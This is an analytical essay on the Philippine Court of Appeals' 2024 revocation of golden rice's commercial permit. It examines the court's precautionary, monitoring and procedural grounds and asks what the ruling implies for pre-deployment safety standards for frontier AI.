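# The Philippine golden rice ruling and the standard of safety for releasing frontier AI

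## Golden rice, frontier AI and the question that joins them

Golden rice is rice engineered to make beta-carotene, which the human body turns into vitamin A. In July 2021 the Philippine government allowed farmers to grow it commercially. Less than three years later the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) revoked that permission, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crop's effects. Meanwhile, legislators and researchers have been working out what developers of the most capable AI systems should have to show before releasing them. The court withheld a technology with a plausible benefit because its risks were uncertain, so its ruling is a useful case for examining whether the same rule could work for AI.

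### The crop

Vitamin A deficiency is common where people live mostly on a staple such as white rice, which supplies almost none of the vitamin. It damages eyesight, sometimes causing blindness, and weakens the immune system, so children die of infections they might otherwise have survived. More than 15 percent of children under six in the Philippines have the deficiency, according to the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), part of the Department of Agriculture.

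PhilRice leads the development of golden rice in the Philippines with the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI). The version in the court case is called GR2E, after the particular insertion of new DNA that all its plants inherit. Ordinary rice makes beta-carotene in its leaves but not in the endosperm, the starchy part of the grain that remains after milling. GR2E makes it in both. Its developers meant it to supplement existing programmes by supplying part of the daily vitamin A requirement to people who eat rice at most meals. PhilRice estimates that it could double the vitamin A intake of children in the poorest 40 percent of the population.

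Opponents dispute even the rice's nutritional benefit. In August 2019, a group of them wrote to the Department of Health about an Indian study that they said had found negligible beta-carotene in the rice and quick degradation in storage.

### A permit granted, then revoked

A genetically modified crop reaches Philippine farms by way of several biosafety permits, which the Bureau of Plant Industry, another office of the Department of Agriculture, issues separately. After tests in containment, a developer needs a permit to plant field trials, a permit for use as food and feed or for processing, and a permit for commercial growing. The Philippine Court of Appeals recorded these dates for golden rice:

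| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2017 | PhilRice applies for field trials, and with IRRI for food and feed use |
| 20 May 2019 | The Bureau of Plant Industry permits field trials |
| 10 December 2019 | The bureau permits use as food and feed, and processing |
| 21 July 2021 | The bureau permits commercial growing |
| 17 October 2022 | Opponents petition the Supreme Court |
| 18 April 2023 | The Supreme Court issues a writ of kalikasan |
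| 17 April 2024 | The Court of Appeals revokes the commercial permit |

More than two years passed before the first permit. The standard time for an evaluation under the present system is 35 to 40 working days, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops. *Lessons from the 'Humanitarian Golden Rice' project* (2010), a paper from the project's own side, had already blamed regulation for a delay of at least ten years.

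With that history it is tempting to file the 2024 ruling as one more delay. That gets the case wrong. The regulators had finished. The bureau had issued all three permits, and in April 2022 it approved the registration of the seed. By February 2023 farmers in Sibalom, in the province of Antique, were growing the rice in a pilot, as Pulta (2024), in *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*, reported for the state news agency. The Philippines had become the first country to allow commercial growing, according to ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice*, and food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had cleared the rice as well. (The opponents' reply on that last point was that people in those countries do not generally plant golden rice or eat it.)

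The difference between a delay and a revocation matters for any comparison with AI. A regulator who has not yet approved a product may still be reviewing the evidence, whereas a court that revokes an approval overrules officials who have already reviewed it. Every later applicant then learns that passing the regulator's tests may not secure a lasting approval.

### The parties and the writ

Six organisations and eight individuals brought the case. The first listed is MASIPAG, whose full Filipino name means roughly "farmers and scientists for the development of agriculture". Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) describes it as a network of farmers, scientists and non-government organisations. The other five organisations were Greenpeace Southeast Asia, the community development group SEARICE, the peasant movement KMP, a climate network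 and a children's alliance.

They sued the secretaries of agriculture, environment and health, the director of the Bureau of Plant Industry, PhilRice, and the University of the Philippines Los Baños. They included the university because the petition also challenged its Bt eggplant, which carries a bacterial gene that protects the plant from an insect that bores into it. Every respondent was a public body or a public official, and none was a seed company. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a legal challenge to a model would probably involve different kinds of parties.

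The opponents had been objecting since April 2017, when MASIPAG and Greenpeace sent the bureau a joint protest letter. In August 2021, soon after they found the permits on the department's website, several of them appealed to the Secretary of Agriculture. They complained about procedure, saying that the biosafety committee for the trial in Isabela province had lacked a local elected official and that the bureau had not posted the applications and assessments online. They also raised safety objections, chiefly that scientists had reached no consensus on modified crops and that Filipinos would bear the risks without any scheme for liability or redress. Secretary William Dar dismissed the appeal in June 2022. He found that the bureau had followed its rules and judged that the benefits of growing the crops outweighed the adverse effects.

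The petitioners then asked the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan. *Kalikasan* is Filipino for nature, and the writ is a remedy against large-scale threats to the constitutional right to a healthy environment. Government lawyers, citing an earlier Supreme Court case, listed what a petitioner has to show:

- an actual or threatened violation of the right to "a balanced and healthful ecology";
- an unlawful act or omission, by an official or a private party, from which the violation arises;
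- environmental damage serious enough to harm the life, health or property of people in two or more cities or provinces.

A threatened violation is enough, so nobody has to wait for the damage to happen. But the threat has to come from an unlawful act, which helps explain why a dispute about food safety involved so much argument about committee membership and website postings.

The Supreme Court issued the writ in April 2023, and its immediate effect was to make the respondents answer the petition. The Court then referred the case to the Court of Appeals, the country's second-highest court, to hear evidence and give judgment. A division of three justices did so a year later, in a 143-page decision. They modified it in August 2024, and PhilRice has since asked the Supreme Court to reverse both rulings.

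### Frontier AI and pre-deployment standards

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can stop being frontier AI within months. GR2E, by contrast, is a single fixed genetic modification, and farmers in 2023 planted the same one that regulators had examined in 2019.

A pre-deployment standard is a condition that an AI developer must meet before releasing a model or putting it to use. It can be as light as publishing some test results or as heavy as obtaining a government licence. Carpenter and Ezell call the heavy end "approval regulation" in *An FDA for AI?*. The developer must carry out at least a minimum of experiments, and the government grants or refuses a licence based partly or wholly on the results. The title refers to the US Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines this way. Philippine biosafety permits also fit the definition,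 with field trials as the experiments and the commercial permit as the licence. Carpenter and Ezell see several reasons to think that approval regulation would suit the risks of frontier AI badly if governments applied it simplistically.

### What kind of precedent this is

In law, a precedent is a ruling that later courts must follow or at least consider. The golden rice ruling is not a precedent for AI, because it concerns two crops and binds nobody outside the Philippines. Its authority is limited even there, since Philippine courts take their binding precedents from the Supreme Court, and the ruling has been appealed to that court.

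The Supreme Court once decided a case much like this one, then undid its decision. In April 2012 MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others sought the same writ against field trials of Bt eggplant. The Court of Appeals stopped the trials in 2013. In December 2015 the Supreme Court agreed, reasoning that the risk of severe and permanent harm remained uncertain. It also struck down the biosafety rules then in force and froze new applications for modified crops. Less than eight months later it set all of this aside. The trials had ended and the permits had expired, and the justices now said that ruling on the merits had been improper. The government had meanwhile written new rules, under which golden rice later received its permits. The 2015 decision was no longer binding by the time golden rice came to court.

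People also use "precedent" more loosely, for an event that shows something can be done. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses modified crops this way. To show that holding AI back would not be unheard of, she lists economically valuable technologies, including the genetic modification of foods, that seem to have advanced or spread far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. The golden rice ruling could go on her list, but only as another example of a society stopping something. It would not show whether stopping was wise, and Grace allows that such caution is "probably-excessive" in some cases.

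The ruling is useful mainly as an example of how a standard is applied. A law or proposal gives the wording of a standard, and a dispute over a real permit also shows how people apply it: who has to produce which evidence, how much weight judges give to a regulator's findings, and what they want to see before they let the work resume. AI regulation has had little time to produce such cases.

### Earlier comparisons, and the question

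Others have already compared modified crops with AI. The article *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* opens with a description that could apply to either, of a promising, largely American technology that most scientists consider safe but some commentators fear could cause planet-wide catastrophe if used carelessly or maliciously.

*Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, a 2023 forum study, looks more closely at the history of European campaigns against modified crops to judge whether protest could bring about a pause in AI. Its author spent 70 to 80 hours on the campaigns and surveyed six historians. The campaigners won a de facto moratorium on new approvals from 1999 to 2002, against a rich industry and without a disaster to point to. The author acknowledges that the parallel fails in some respects. European governments could restrict crops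 on their own, whereas AI has become part of a rivalry between the United States and China and may need an international agreement. European shoppers also saw little benefit in modified food, while many people already use AI every day. Golden rice is closer to AI in this respect than to the crops in the study, because it is grown specifically to benefit the people who eat it.

Some arguments about AI also draw directly on the argument about crops. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and co-authors, argues for precaution on modified organisms and discusses golden rice. It holds that an error from such a technology would do much more harm than an equivalent benefit would do good. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites that paper for the precautionary principle when describing how the Princeton researchers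 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against the principle in their book *AI Snake Oil*. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, takes the phrase "full scientific certainty", which the Philippine judges also used, from international environmental law. It argues that a lack of such certainty about whether AI threatens human survival does not excuse states that fail to regulate it.

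These works mostly compare technologies, protest movements or legal principles. The golden rice ruling lets us ask more narrowly whether the Court of Appeals demanded certainty that the crop was safe, and whether such a demand would work for frontier AI.

The phrase about certainty doesn't settle what the court required for approval, because judges can cite uncertainty as their reason for intervening without making certainty a condition of approval. Pulta reports that the court tied the end of its ban to stronger risk assessment and monitoring by government agencies, which the agencies can provide. Nobody can provide full certainty about the effects of a food or an AI model, so if the court did require it, the standard amounts to a permanent ban.

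## What the Court of Appeals decided, and on what grounds

In *MASIPAG v. Secretary of the Department of Agriculture* (2024), the Court of Appeals of the Philippines gave four grounds for its ruling on golden rice and Bt eggplant. One was the crops' potential risks to the environment and public health, which was the only reason the Philippine Star gave in *CA halts planting of Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (Galvez, 2024). The judges also found that officials had failed to monitor the crops, that the biosafety rules had gaps, and that a committee behind the field trials had lacked an elected member. To tell whether the court demanded certainty, we need to know which ground supported which order.

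Justice Jennifer Joy Ong wrote the decision. Apolinario Bruselas, who chaired the division, and Geraldine Fiel-Macaraig joined it. The three justices heard witnesses in November and December 2023. For the experts they used "hot-tubbing", a procedure in which experts from both sides testify together and answer the judges' questions. The justices asked many questions, and long stretches of the ruling are transcript.

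### Disagreement among the experts

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has established a harm scientifically. Under Rule 20 of the Philippine rules for environmental cases, a court must apply the principle when there is "a lack of full scientific certainty" that a human activity causes an environmental effect. That phrase defines when the principle applies, not how much evidence from a developer would be enough. Rule 20's only guidance on the amount of evidence is that the right to a healthy environment gets "the benefit of the doubt".

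The judges looked for three conditions: uncertainty, possible irreversible harm, and possible serious harm. When all three are present, they said, the burden of evidence shifts to whoever wants to change the status quo, in this case the developers and the regulators. The official annotations to the rules describe this shift as a last resort for cases in which the ordinary rules of evidence would be unfair to the people trying to protect the environment.

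The experts disagreed on nearly everything, which made uncertainty easy to find. Teodoro Mendoza, one of the petitioners, testified that a person would have to eat 20 kilograms of golden rice a day to get the vitamin A required. Gene Nisperos, a community physician on the same side, worried instead that vitamin A would build up to toxic levels in healthy children. Cecilia Acuin, a nutritionist testifying for PhilRice, put the toxic dose at 625 kilograms of cooked rice a day. The opponents also said that golden rice yielded a third less than the variety it came from. The developers replied that this was true of GR2R, a different genetic insertion from the one in the case.

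The judges could have settled that last point by checking which plants the yield figures came from, but they didn't, and they didn't try to settle the argument over doses either. The important fact for them was that the experts had reached no consensus.

The court accepted that a "comprehensive literature" shows genetically modified foods to be safe. But it said it could not rule out serious risks, given independent studies and anecdotes from the petitioners. Statements by Vivencio Mamaril, who had chaired the agriculture department's biosafety committee, did not help the government. He said its assessors reviewed scientific literature and ran no experiments. He saw no reason to repeat work done elsewhere, since he considered rice in the Philippines the same as rice in other countries.

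The testimony the judges quoted is weaker than their conclusion. An organic farmer told them he feared for his livelihood and his health, but when Justice Fiel-Macaraig asked how the rice would affect his health, he conceded that the direct impact would not be great and began talking about farm chemicals instead. Mendoza listed cases of modified rice contaminating ordinary rice in China in 2005, the United States in 2006 and India in 2021. None involved golden rice, and the harm he described in the American case was to farmers' export sales. Debal Deb, another expert for the petitioners, argued that modified rice is likely to cross-pollinate with other varieties that flower at the same time, and that earlier experiments had not recorded when the flowers opened and closed. Nisperos had seen more skin complaints in villages near Bt corn, which, like Bt eggplant but unlike golden rice, makes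 its own insecticide. He admitted that he had been unable to do a complete study.

None of these witnesses reported harm from golden rice. Contamination is their most serious point, because a gene that has spread through a seed supply is very hard to remove. That is an argument that the harm would be irreversible, but it is little evidence that the harm would be serious. Russell Reinke, an expert for PhilRice, had testified that mixed seed affected product quality but not the environment, and that the country's heirloom rice grows in separate areas. The judges did not explain why he was wrong.

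This is the only ground on which the court comes close to demanding certainty. It observed that the "overall safety guarantee" of the crops was still unknown, and it did not say how weak an opposing study or anecdote must be before it stops counting. A developer cannot remove the anecdotes by adding favourable studies, however many it adds.

### How the three conditions came back

The Supreme Court had already used the three conditions in 2015 to stop the Bt eggplant trials, in a decision it later set aside.

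The University of the Philippines Los Baños tested the eggplant in containment from 2007 to 2009. In 2010 it obtained two-year permits for open field trials at sites from Pangasinan in the north to Davao in the south. In April 2012, the petitioners complained that the trials lacked environmental clearance and adequate consultation, and that no independent, peer-reviewed study showed the eggplant was safe. The developers answered that its safety as food was irrelevant at that stage because nobody would eat it. The permits required workers to chop, boil and bury whatever the analysts did not need.

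The Court of Appeals ordered the eggplant trials to stop in 2013, when they were already over. The Supreme Court upheld the order, stressing that eggplant is a staple vegetable grown mostly by poor smallholders in a country with rich biodiversity.

In July 2016, the Supreme Court of the Philippines dismissed *International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-Biotech Applications v. Greenpeace Southeast Asia* as moot. It blamed the petitioners for filing only months before the permits ran out, when the field work was finished. It added that a ruling on the merits would tend to hinder research, and that any future threat to the public was "more imagined than real" because the project had never gone beyond field tests. Justice Marvic Leonen, concurring, urged judges to practise "principled restraint" and leave policy to the other branches of government.

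The 2015 reasoning reappeared in *PTK2 H2O Corporation v. Court of Appeals*, which the Supreme Court of the Philippines decided in 2021. A company had contracted to supply Tagaytay City with 50,000 cubic metres of water a day from four rivers in Cavite province. The Supreme Court found all three conditions present, shifted the burden to the company and stopped the project. The golden rice judges cited this case for the conditions, and their footnote shows that the 2021 justices had drawn on the eggplant decision of December 2015, which was withdrawn in 2016.

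The evidence in the two cases was very different. In the river case, the objectors had measurements. The contract volume exceeded the 45,987 cubic metres a day that the company's water permits allowed. At one river, the permits let the company extract about half of the discharge from the springs that fed it, though the recommended maximum was 30 percent. The company offered no figures in reply. The Supreme Court concluded that a preponderance of the evidence (more evidence for than against) showed a threat of damage, and it halted the work until the company made suitable changes, beginning with lower extraction rates.

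In the golden rice case, the developers had the measurements, which came from field trials and compositional tests. The judges did not find that harm was more likely than not. They applied the test from the river case, although the evidence on record in that case was very different.

### Who was watching

The monitoring ground is stronger. Several departments jointly issue Philippine biosafety rules as circulars. The 2016 circular, which governed golden rice, required the Bureau of Plant Industry and the environment and health departments to monitor commercial growing, and the bureau to publish a consolidated report. The judges wanted to know what was being done to meet these requirements.

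Desiree Hautea, who spoke for the eggplant project, told them that developers follow up on the varieties they release and that anybody with contrary data can submit it to the bureau, which would then review the permit. Justice Bruselas restated this less kindly. The regulator, as he understood it, had no system of its own and left it to the developer to look after the product and "for the consumer to raise his hand". Justice Ong put it more briefly still: "the BPI just waits". (BPI is the bureau.)

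Other witnesses tried to defend the bureau's monitoring but mostly weakened its case. Flerida Cariño, a risk assessor, said that a food safety division of the bureau regularly scanned the scientific literature. Ong pointed out the next day that research takes years to reach publication. Geronima Eusebio, who ran the bureau's biotechnology office, said that her staff visited fields of modified crops twice each season, 45 and 75 days in, and that farmers could raise problems with them then. But the visits were meant to check for insects developing resistance and for effects on other organisms. Complaints from the public went through the agriculture department's general website. Eusebio confirmed that consumers' health was not monitored, because assessors had established substantial equivalence, the finding that a modified crop matches its ordinary counterpart except for the intended change.

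Monica Garcia-Alonso, a government expert, defended that choice. She argued that a monitoring programme makes no sense if a risk assessment finds no likely harm, and that regulators should focus on things they have reason to think dangerous. Bruselas asked whether it mattered that golden rice was being introduced for the first time, with no record of wide consumption abroad to rely on.

Elenita Daño, testifying for the petitioners, replied that farmers in Mindanao had crossed modified corn, approved as animal feed, with *tinigib*, a white corn that people there eat as a staple. The result, known as *sige-sige* corn, spread widely without any permit. She said people had reported it to the bureau's regional office but nothing happened. She thought it unreasonable to expect poor communities without electricity to walk for days to report a problem that the regulator was not looking for.

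Ong then asked how anyone would trace Bt eggplant seed once a buyer resold it. Hautea said the conditions were printed on the seed packet, though she could not recall the wording.

Much of this exchange concerned eggplant and corn, and the testimony on golden rice was somewhat more favourable. Ong acknowledged that in its pilot programme PhilRice worked through local governments, recorded the names of people who received the rice and followed up with them. But PhilRice was the developer, and Mamaril confirmed that his committee had done no contamination study after the commercial permit and that nobody had assessed health effects after the permits were issued. The Court of Appeals concluded that the government was conducting no "genuine, exhaustive, independent, and active" monitoring and had left this job to developers and the public.

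Garcia-Alonso's argument about where a regulator should spend its time is sensible, but it fails as a legal defence because the circular required monitoring even if no assessor had first identified a hazard. The judges could therefore find a breach without deciding who was right about the rice. The breach was the unlawful omission that a writ of kalikasan requires. It also justified a second remedy, the writ of continuing mandamus, by which a court orders officials to perform a duty under environmental law and supervises them until they have done it. The judges said that the bureau must monitor, but that they were not dictating how it should do so.

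### Gaps in the rules

The judges also criticised the rules themselves, including a 2021 circular that had replaced the 2016 one. They found its monitoring section too general because the circular sets out step by step how to obtain a permit but only names the bodies responsible for monitoring.

They also objected that nobody had to label the crops. Reinke said that golden rice "announces itself" by its yellow colour. Hautea said that shoppers could recognise Bt eggplant by its shape, its colour and the absence of borers. Ong asked about a customer looking at ordinary eggplants in a grocery, and the court later remarked that not all consumers know the different varieties of eggplant.

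The judges also worried about processing times. The drafters of the 2021 circular had taken their deadlines from a law against red tape, which gives agencies a fixed number of days to act on permits. Bruselas asked whether approving a new gene in a food crop was really comparable to licensing a supermarket. Eusebio replied that the count pauses whenever assessors ask for more information, so the nominal 45 days becomes six or seven months in practice. Cariño, who had helped draft the circular, confirmed the practice but could not say whether the text provided for it. The concern does not apply to golden rice, because PhilRice applied for its commercial permit in October 2020, under the older circular, and waited nine months.

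The complaint about expiry dates does apply to golden rice. Under the 2021 circular, permits for food use and commercial growing no longer expire, and Eusebio testified that this covered permits already issued. Together, the lack of a renewal date and the lack of active monitoring mean that nothing would oblige the bureau to look at golden rice again unless someone brought it new information.

PhilRice argued that all this was a matter of policy, and that a court should not substitute its political judgment for that of accountable bodies. The judges answered that the Constitution gives Philippine courts a wide power to check the other branches for grave abuse of discretion, and that the writ exists for cases where regulation has fallen short. That may justify reviewing the agencies' conduct, but it less clearly justifies telling them what a labelling rule should contain. This part of the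 decision fits poorly with the restraint Leonen urged in 2016.

### The missing elected official

The last ground concerns a procedural requirement, not science. Under the 2016 circular, an institution planning a field trial had to set up a biosafety committee of at least five people to assess the risks and endorse the application. Two members had to represent the community, and one of those two had to be an elected local official. The Supreme Court had listed this requirement among the improvements in the new rules when it dismissed the eggplant case.

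PhilRice ran its trials in two provinces, Nueva Ecija and Isabela. Five people endorsed the Isabela application in February 2017: two members of PhilRice's own station, the municipal agricultural officer, a member of a farming and fisheries council, and Beatriz Acob, president of a federation of rural improvement clubs. None sat as an elected official. The bureau issued the trial permit on 20 May 2019. Eight days later PhilRice asked to reconstitute the committee with an elected official on it, and received approval on 29 July.

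Acob was in fact an elected village councillor when she endorsed the application. The court held that this did not count, because the application listed her as the federation's president and she had given the same affiliation on an attendance sheet. That sheet is from 5 July 2018, five days after her term as councillor ended, so it is poor evidence of the role she had acted in the year before. The court had better evidence in that PhilRice and the bureau both admitted the 2017 committee had no elected official.

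The government argued that the circular required the committee "prior to" the field trial, and an elected official had joined by then. The judges replied that the same sentence referred to institutions "applying for and granted" permits, so the committee had to be complete both when the institution applied and when it received the permit. The government's reading of that sentence is at least as natural as the judges'. But an application also had to carry the committee's endorsement after a risk assessment, and it is hard to see how a committee could validly endorse something before it was properly formed.

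The court reasoned that the trial permit was invalid because the committee was defective. A commercial permit requires a valid field trial, so the bureau should never have issued this one. The trial permit's expiry in 2021 made no difference, because the commercial permit still depended on it.

That argument does not depend on whether golden rice is safe. The court would have struck down the commercial permit even if every expert had agreed that the rice was harmless, and by the same reasoning it would have upheld a permit for a dangerous crop if the committee had been complete. Uncertainty did affect how strictly the judges read the rule. They refused to accept "substantial compliance" because, they said, the potential risks left no room for leniency. But a court could require strict compliance without relying on that reason.

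It is also not clear that the omission changed anything. According to the government's lawyers, the elected council of San Mateo, the town in Isabela where the trial took place, held a public hearing and fully supported the trial. The judges said that having an elected member provided an opportunity for public participation and accountability, but they did not discuss the council's vote.

### The orders

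The court made eight orders:

1. It granted the writ of kalikasan.
2. It issued a writ of continuing mandamus against the government agencies.
3. It told the university to stop growing Bt eggplant commercially and to stop activities under its permit.
4. It revoked PhilRice's permit for the commercial growing of golden rice.
5. It told PhilRice to stop growing golden rice commercially and to stop activities under that permit.
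6. It barred commercial growing of both crops, and activities relating to them, until the agencies submit "proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements".
7. It ordered the agencies to submit concrete mechanisms for monitoring, and measures to strengthen risk assessment.
8. It froze every application involving a genetically modified organism, from laboratory work in containment to importation, until the agencies comply with the seventh order.

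PhilRice received the decision two days later and acknowledged that it had to stop.

The court revoked the golden rice permit but stopped work on Bt eggplant without revoking anything. The judges had applied precaution to both crops and found monitoring lacking for both, but they found the committee problem only with golden rice (they declined to examine the eggplant's old trial permit). They wrote that revocation "is now in order" at the end of their discussion of the Isabela committee. The loss of the permit, the best-known result of the case, therefore rests most directly on the ground that has nothing to do with safety.

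Even if an appeal succeeded on that point, the bar on growing golden rice commercially would remain, as it does for the eggplant, until the agencies produced their "proof of safety". The court did not define that phrase, which might mean certainty, as the passages on precaution suggest, or a competent assessment followed by real monitoring, as the seventh order suggests. The court also asked the agencies for the proof, although the developers hold most of the data.

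The freeze on applications also covered organisms that no witness had discussed and research confined to the laboratory. Some of that research might have answered the judges' questions.

### The benefit left out

In nearly seventy pages, the judges summarised the evidence on what golden rice might do for people who lack vitamin A but never weighed it. The government's lawyers said that the rice could supply 30 to 50 percent of the daily requirement. Reynante Ordonio, testifying for PhilRice, said that severe deficiency can be fatal. The petitioners' experts disputed the need for the rice, saying that the deficiency was only a moderate public health concern and that other foods contain more vitamin A. A court could have decided for either side on this question.

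The law did not require this omission. Rule 20 gives an open-ended list of factors that a court may consider when it applies precaution. The list includes threats to human life or health, and a child's risk of blindness is such a threat. The judges also cited the National Biosafety Framework, which requires officials to consider the social and economic benefits of biotechnology along with its risks. They cited the 1992 Rio Declaration as well, which refers to "cost-effective" measures.

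The court's reasoning would be the same whether golden rice prevented thousands of deaths a year or none. Within two weeks, the country's science academy objected that the ruling "unnecessarily delays" overdue innovations, according to NAST PHL's *766 more National Scientists, Academicians and top scientists signed*. The judges had not found the delay necessary on balance, because they had not weighed the possible benefits of releasing the rice.

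### What a lawyer could use elsewhere

Suppose that a lawyer wants to stop some other technology, an AI model for instance, and hopes to borrow from this case.

Precaution is probably the hardest of the court's grounds to apply to AI, though it is the easiest to quote. It depends on a procedural rule specific to Philippine environmental cases, and environmental effects are not what most people fear from software. The principle also has limits within Philippine law. In March 2023 the Supreme Court of the Philippines rejected an appeal from the Water for All Refund Movement, which had invoked precaution against two utilities' handling of sewage. The justices held that petitioners who invoke the principle must still show a prima facie link, meaning some initial evidence that the activity leads to the harm, according to the legal site Jur.ph's *Case Summary (G.R. No. 212581)*. A lawyer whose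 only evidence was expert disagreement might lose under that test.

The monitoring ground is easier to use elsewhere. A challenger needs a law that requires a regulator to monitor a product after release, and proof that the regulator is not doing so. That proof can come from questioning the regulator's own staff, as it did here, and no judge has to understand the technology. The criticisms of the rules are more useful to a legislator than to a litigant, since a court elsewhere may well say that parliament should fix a missing labelling requirement.

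The committee ground would work almost anywhere that approval comes in stages and each stage depends on the last. It is also the easiest to argue, because a lawyer needs only the membership list, the date of the permit and a judge who reads rules strictly. But it works only against a product that needed a permit, so it couldn't be used against an AI model that a company can release without approval.

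## Uncertainty as a reason to act and as a bar to approval

Diplomats wrote the phrase "full scientific certainty" to stop governments from using doubt as an excuse for leaving the environment unprotected, not to govern the approval of products. The golden rice judges used it in a ruling that withdrew a crop regulators had approved. Several legal steps separate those two uses, and one can accept some of them and reject the rest.

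### The wording

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. GDRC's *The Rio Declaration* notes that this was the first worldwide statement of the precautionary principle. A non-binding declaration on the North Sea had already referred to the principle, according to *A Brief Review of the Precautionary Principle* (2021).

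Under Principle 15, a government that wants to restrict a pesticide need not wait for proof that it kills fish. But the possible damage must be serious or irreversible, and the restriction must be worth its cost. Principle 15 contains nothing about burdens of proof or permits. Principle 17 covers proposed activities and requires an environmental impact assessment for those likely to do significant harm, but the assessment can come out in favour of the activity. Principle 11 also includes a warning that one country's environmental standards may impose unwarranted economic and social costs on others, particularly developing countries.

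The Rio Declaration bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Rule 20 of the Philippine Supreme Court's *Rules of Procedure for Environmental Cases* (2010) requires courts to apply precaution when there is such uncertainty and to favour the right to a healthy environment when in doubt, and it omits the condition about cost.

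The rules still limit the principle to threats that are "scientifically plausible", and action need only "avoid or diminish" a threat, not remove it altogether. The Philippine Judicial Academy's *Annotation to the Rules of Procedure for Environmental Cases* explains that Rule 20 lets courts act "before ironclad scientific consensus emerges", but it also confines the principle to cases "where there is truly a doubt in the evidence available". The golden rice judges relied heavily on the *Annotation* but left out this last limit.

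In *Mosqueda*, a 2016 case, the Supreme Court insisted that the precautionary principle applies only where there is real uncertainty. Davao City had invoked the principle to defend a ban on aerial pesticide spraying, and the justices rejected the argument because the city had no scientific study to support it. Alburo Law Offices, a Philippine firm, cites the case in its guide to the principle. The golden rice judges also cited *Mosqueda*, but only on the constitutional rights to health and a healthy environment.

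Under *Joint Department Circular No. 1, series of 2016*, the biosafety circular that governed golden rice, a lack of certainty or consensus about a modified organism's possible harms does not prevent agencies from acting to avoid or minimise them. This provision resembles Principle 15. Under another provision, risk assessors should not treat a lack of knowledge or consensus as a sign that the risk is high, low, acceptable or absent. They have to examine the particular modification and compare its risks with those of the unmodified plant under the same conditions. For GR2E, they have to determine whether it is riskier than ordinary rice, which good evidence can establish without showing that either kind of rice is free of risk.

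The Philippine Court of Appeals reproduced both provisions. Yet in explaining why they granted the writ, the judges said that potentially severe threats to people and the environment arise "by reason of the conflicting scientific views" and uncertainties. They inferred a level of risk from a lack of consensus, contrary to the circular's instructions to assessors. The judges may not have broken any rule, because a court applying Rule 20 is not a risk assessor, but they were enforcing the same circular against the agencies.

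### Three rules under one name

People use "the precautionary principle" for at least three different rules:

- The permissive rule: uncertainty does not forbid protective action. A government may restrict something before anyone has proved harm, though it still has to decide whether the restriction is worthwhile.
- The burden-shifting rule: uncertainty moves the burden of proof to the developer. The developer must produce the evidence, and loses if the question stays unsettled.
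- The proof-first rule: nobody may release a product until somebody has proved it safe.

Burden-shifting and proof-first both require the developer to produce the evidence, but they differ in the standard of proof, meaning how strong that evidence must be. If a developer must show that a new rice is probably as safe as the old one, good trials can do that even if some experts remain unconvinced. But if the developer must remove all serious doubt, no trial will be enough, because an expert can always ask for a longer one.

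In the golden rice ruling, the judges first quote the permissive rule from the Rio Declaration and the circular. Rule 20 then requires the court to apply precaution. Next, the judges shift the burden of proof to the respondents, holding that it was they who wanted to change the status quo. Up to this point, the developers could still have won with good enough evidence.

They did produce evidence, but the judges never stated the standard of proof needed to decide whether it met the burden. The judges asked only whether they could rule out serious risks, and the petitioners' studies and anecdotes were enough to stop them from doing so. They anticipated the reply that the trials were meant to investigate exactly these risks, and answered that the crops' overall safety was still not guaranteed, which is very close to the proof-first rule.

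The court counted the experts' disagreement twice, as its reason for applying the precautionary principle and as its reason for finding that the developers' evidence fell short. If a court does both, the side that wants to change the status quo loses as soon as qualified people disagree, no matter how good the evidence is.

However, the judges did not take this reasoning to its conclusion. They wrote of restraining the developers "for the meantime", until a more effective and realistic mechanism existed to protect people and the environment.

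According to a commentary excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle*, benefits are not the controlling consideration, and a plausible harm is enough to stop a crop even if it is uncertain. The commentary attributes this rule to Principle 15, but the rule fairly describes only the ruling. Principle 15 refers to cost-effective measures, and nobody can tell whether a measure is cost-effective without considering the benefits it gives up.

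### A ban can do harm too

Strong versions of precaution face a well-known objection, which is that they forbid the precautions as well. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made it in a 2003 article, "Beyond the Precautionary Principle", and developed it in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), where golden rice is one of his examples. Applied to the Philippine case, it goes like this:

1. Nobody may take a course that might cause serious harm, even if the harm is uncertain.
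2. Growing golden rice might cause serious harm, for instance by permanently contaminating other varieties.
3. Withholding it might cause serious harm too, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children, and the rice might prevent some of that.
4. The country must either grow the rice or withhold it.
5. So the country breaks the rule whatever it does.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the rule has to reject one of the others. Opponents of golden rice usually dispute the claim that withholding it does harm. Charito Medina, an expert for the petitioners, testified that the rice contains too little beta-carotene to justify a nutritional claim, and others said that vitamin A deficiency was not severe enough to need it. But these are mostly reasons to doubt the benefit, and doubtful harms count under the rule, so opponents would have to show that the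 rice almost certainly would not help. The judges made no such finding.

Another reply is that vitamin A deficiency existed before golden rice, so a ban only fails to prevent it, and law and ordinary morality often treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. But a child who goes blind is no better off because the deficiency predates the rice. It is also hard to describe a court order that makes farmers stop growing a crop as inaction.

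The philosopher Neil Manson argued in "Formulating the Precautionary Principle" (2002) that any precautionary principle has to specify how bad the damage must be, how much evidence must connect it to the activity, and what remedy follows. If a bare possibility is enough evidence, someone can always imagine how the remedy could lead to the catastrophe. Requiring more evidence solves that problem, but then the principle no longer covers every uncertain harm.

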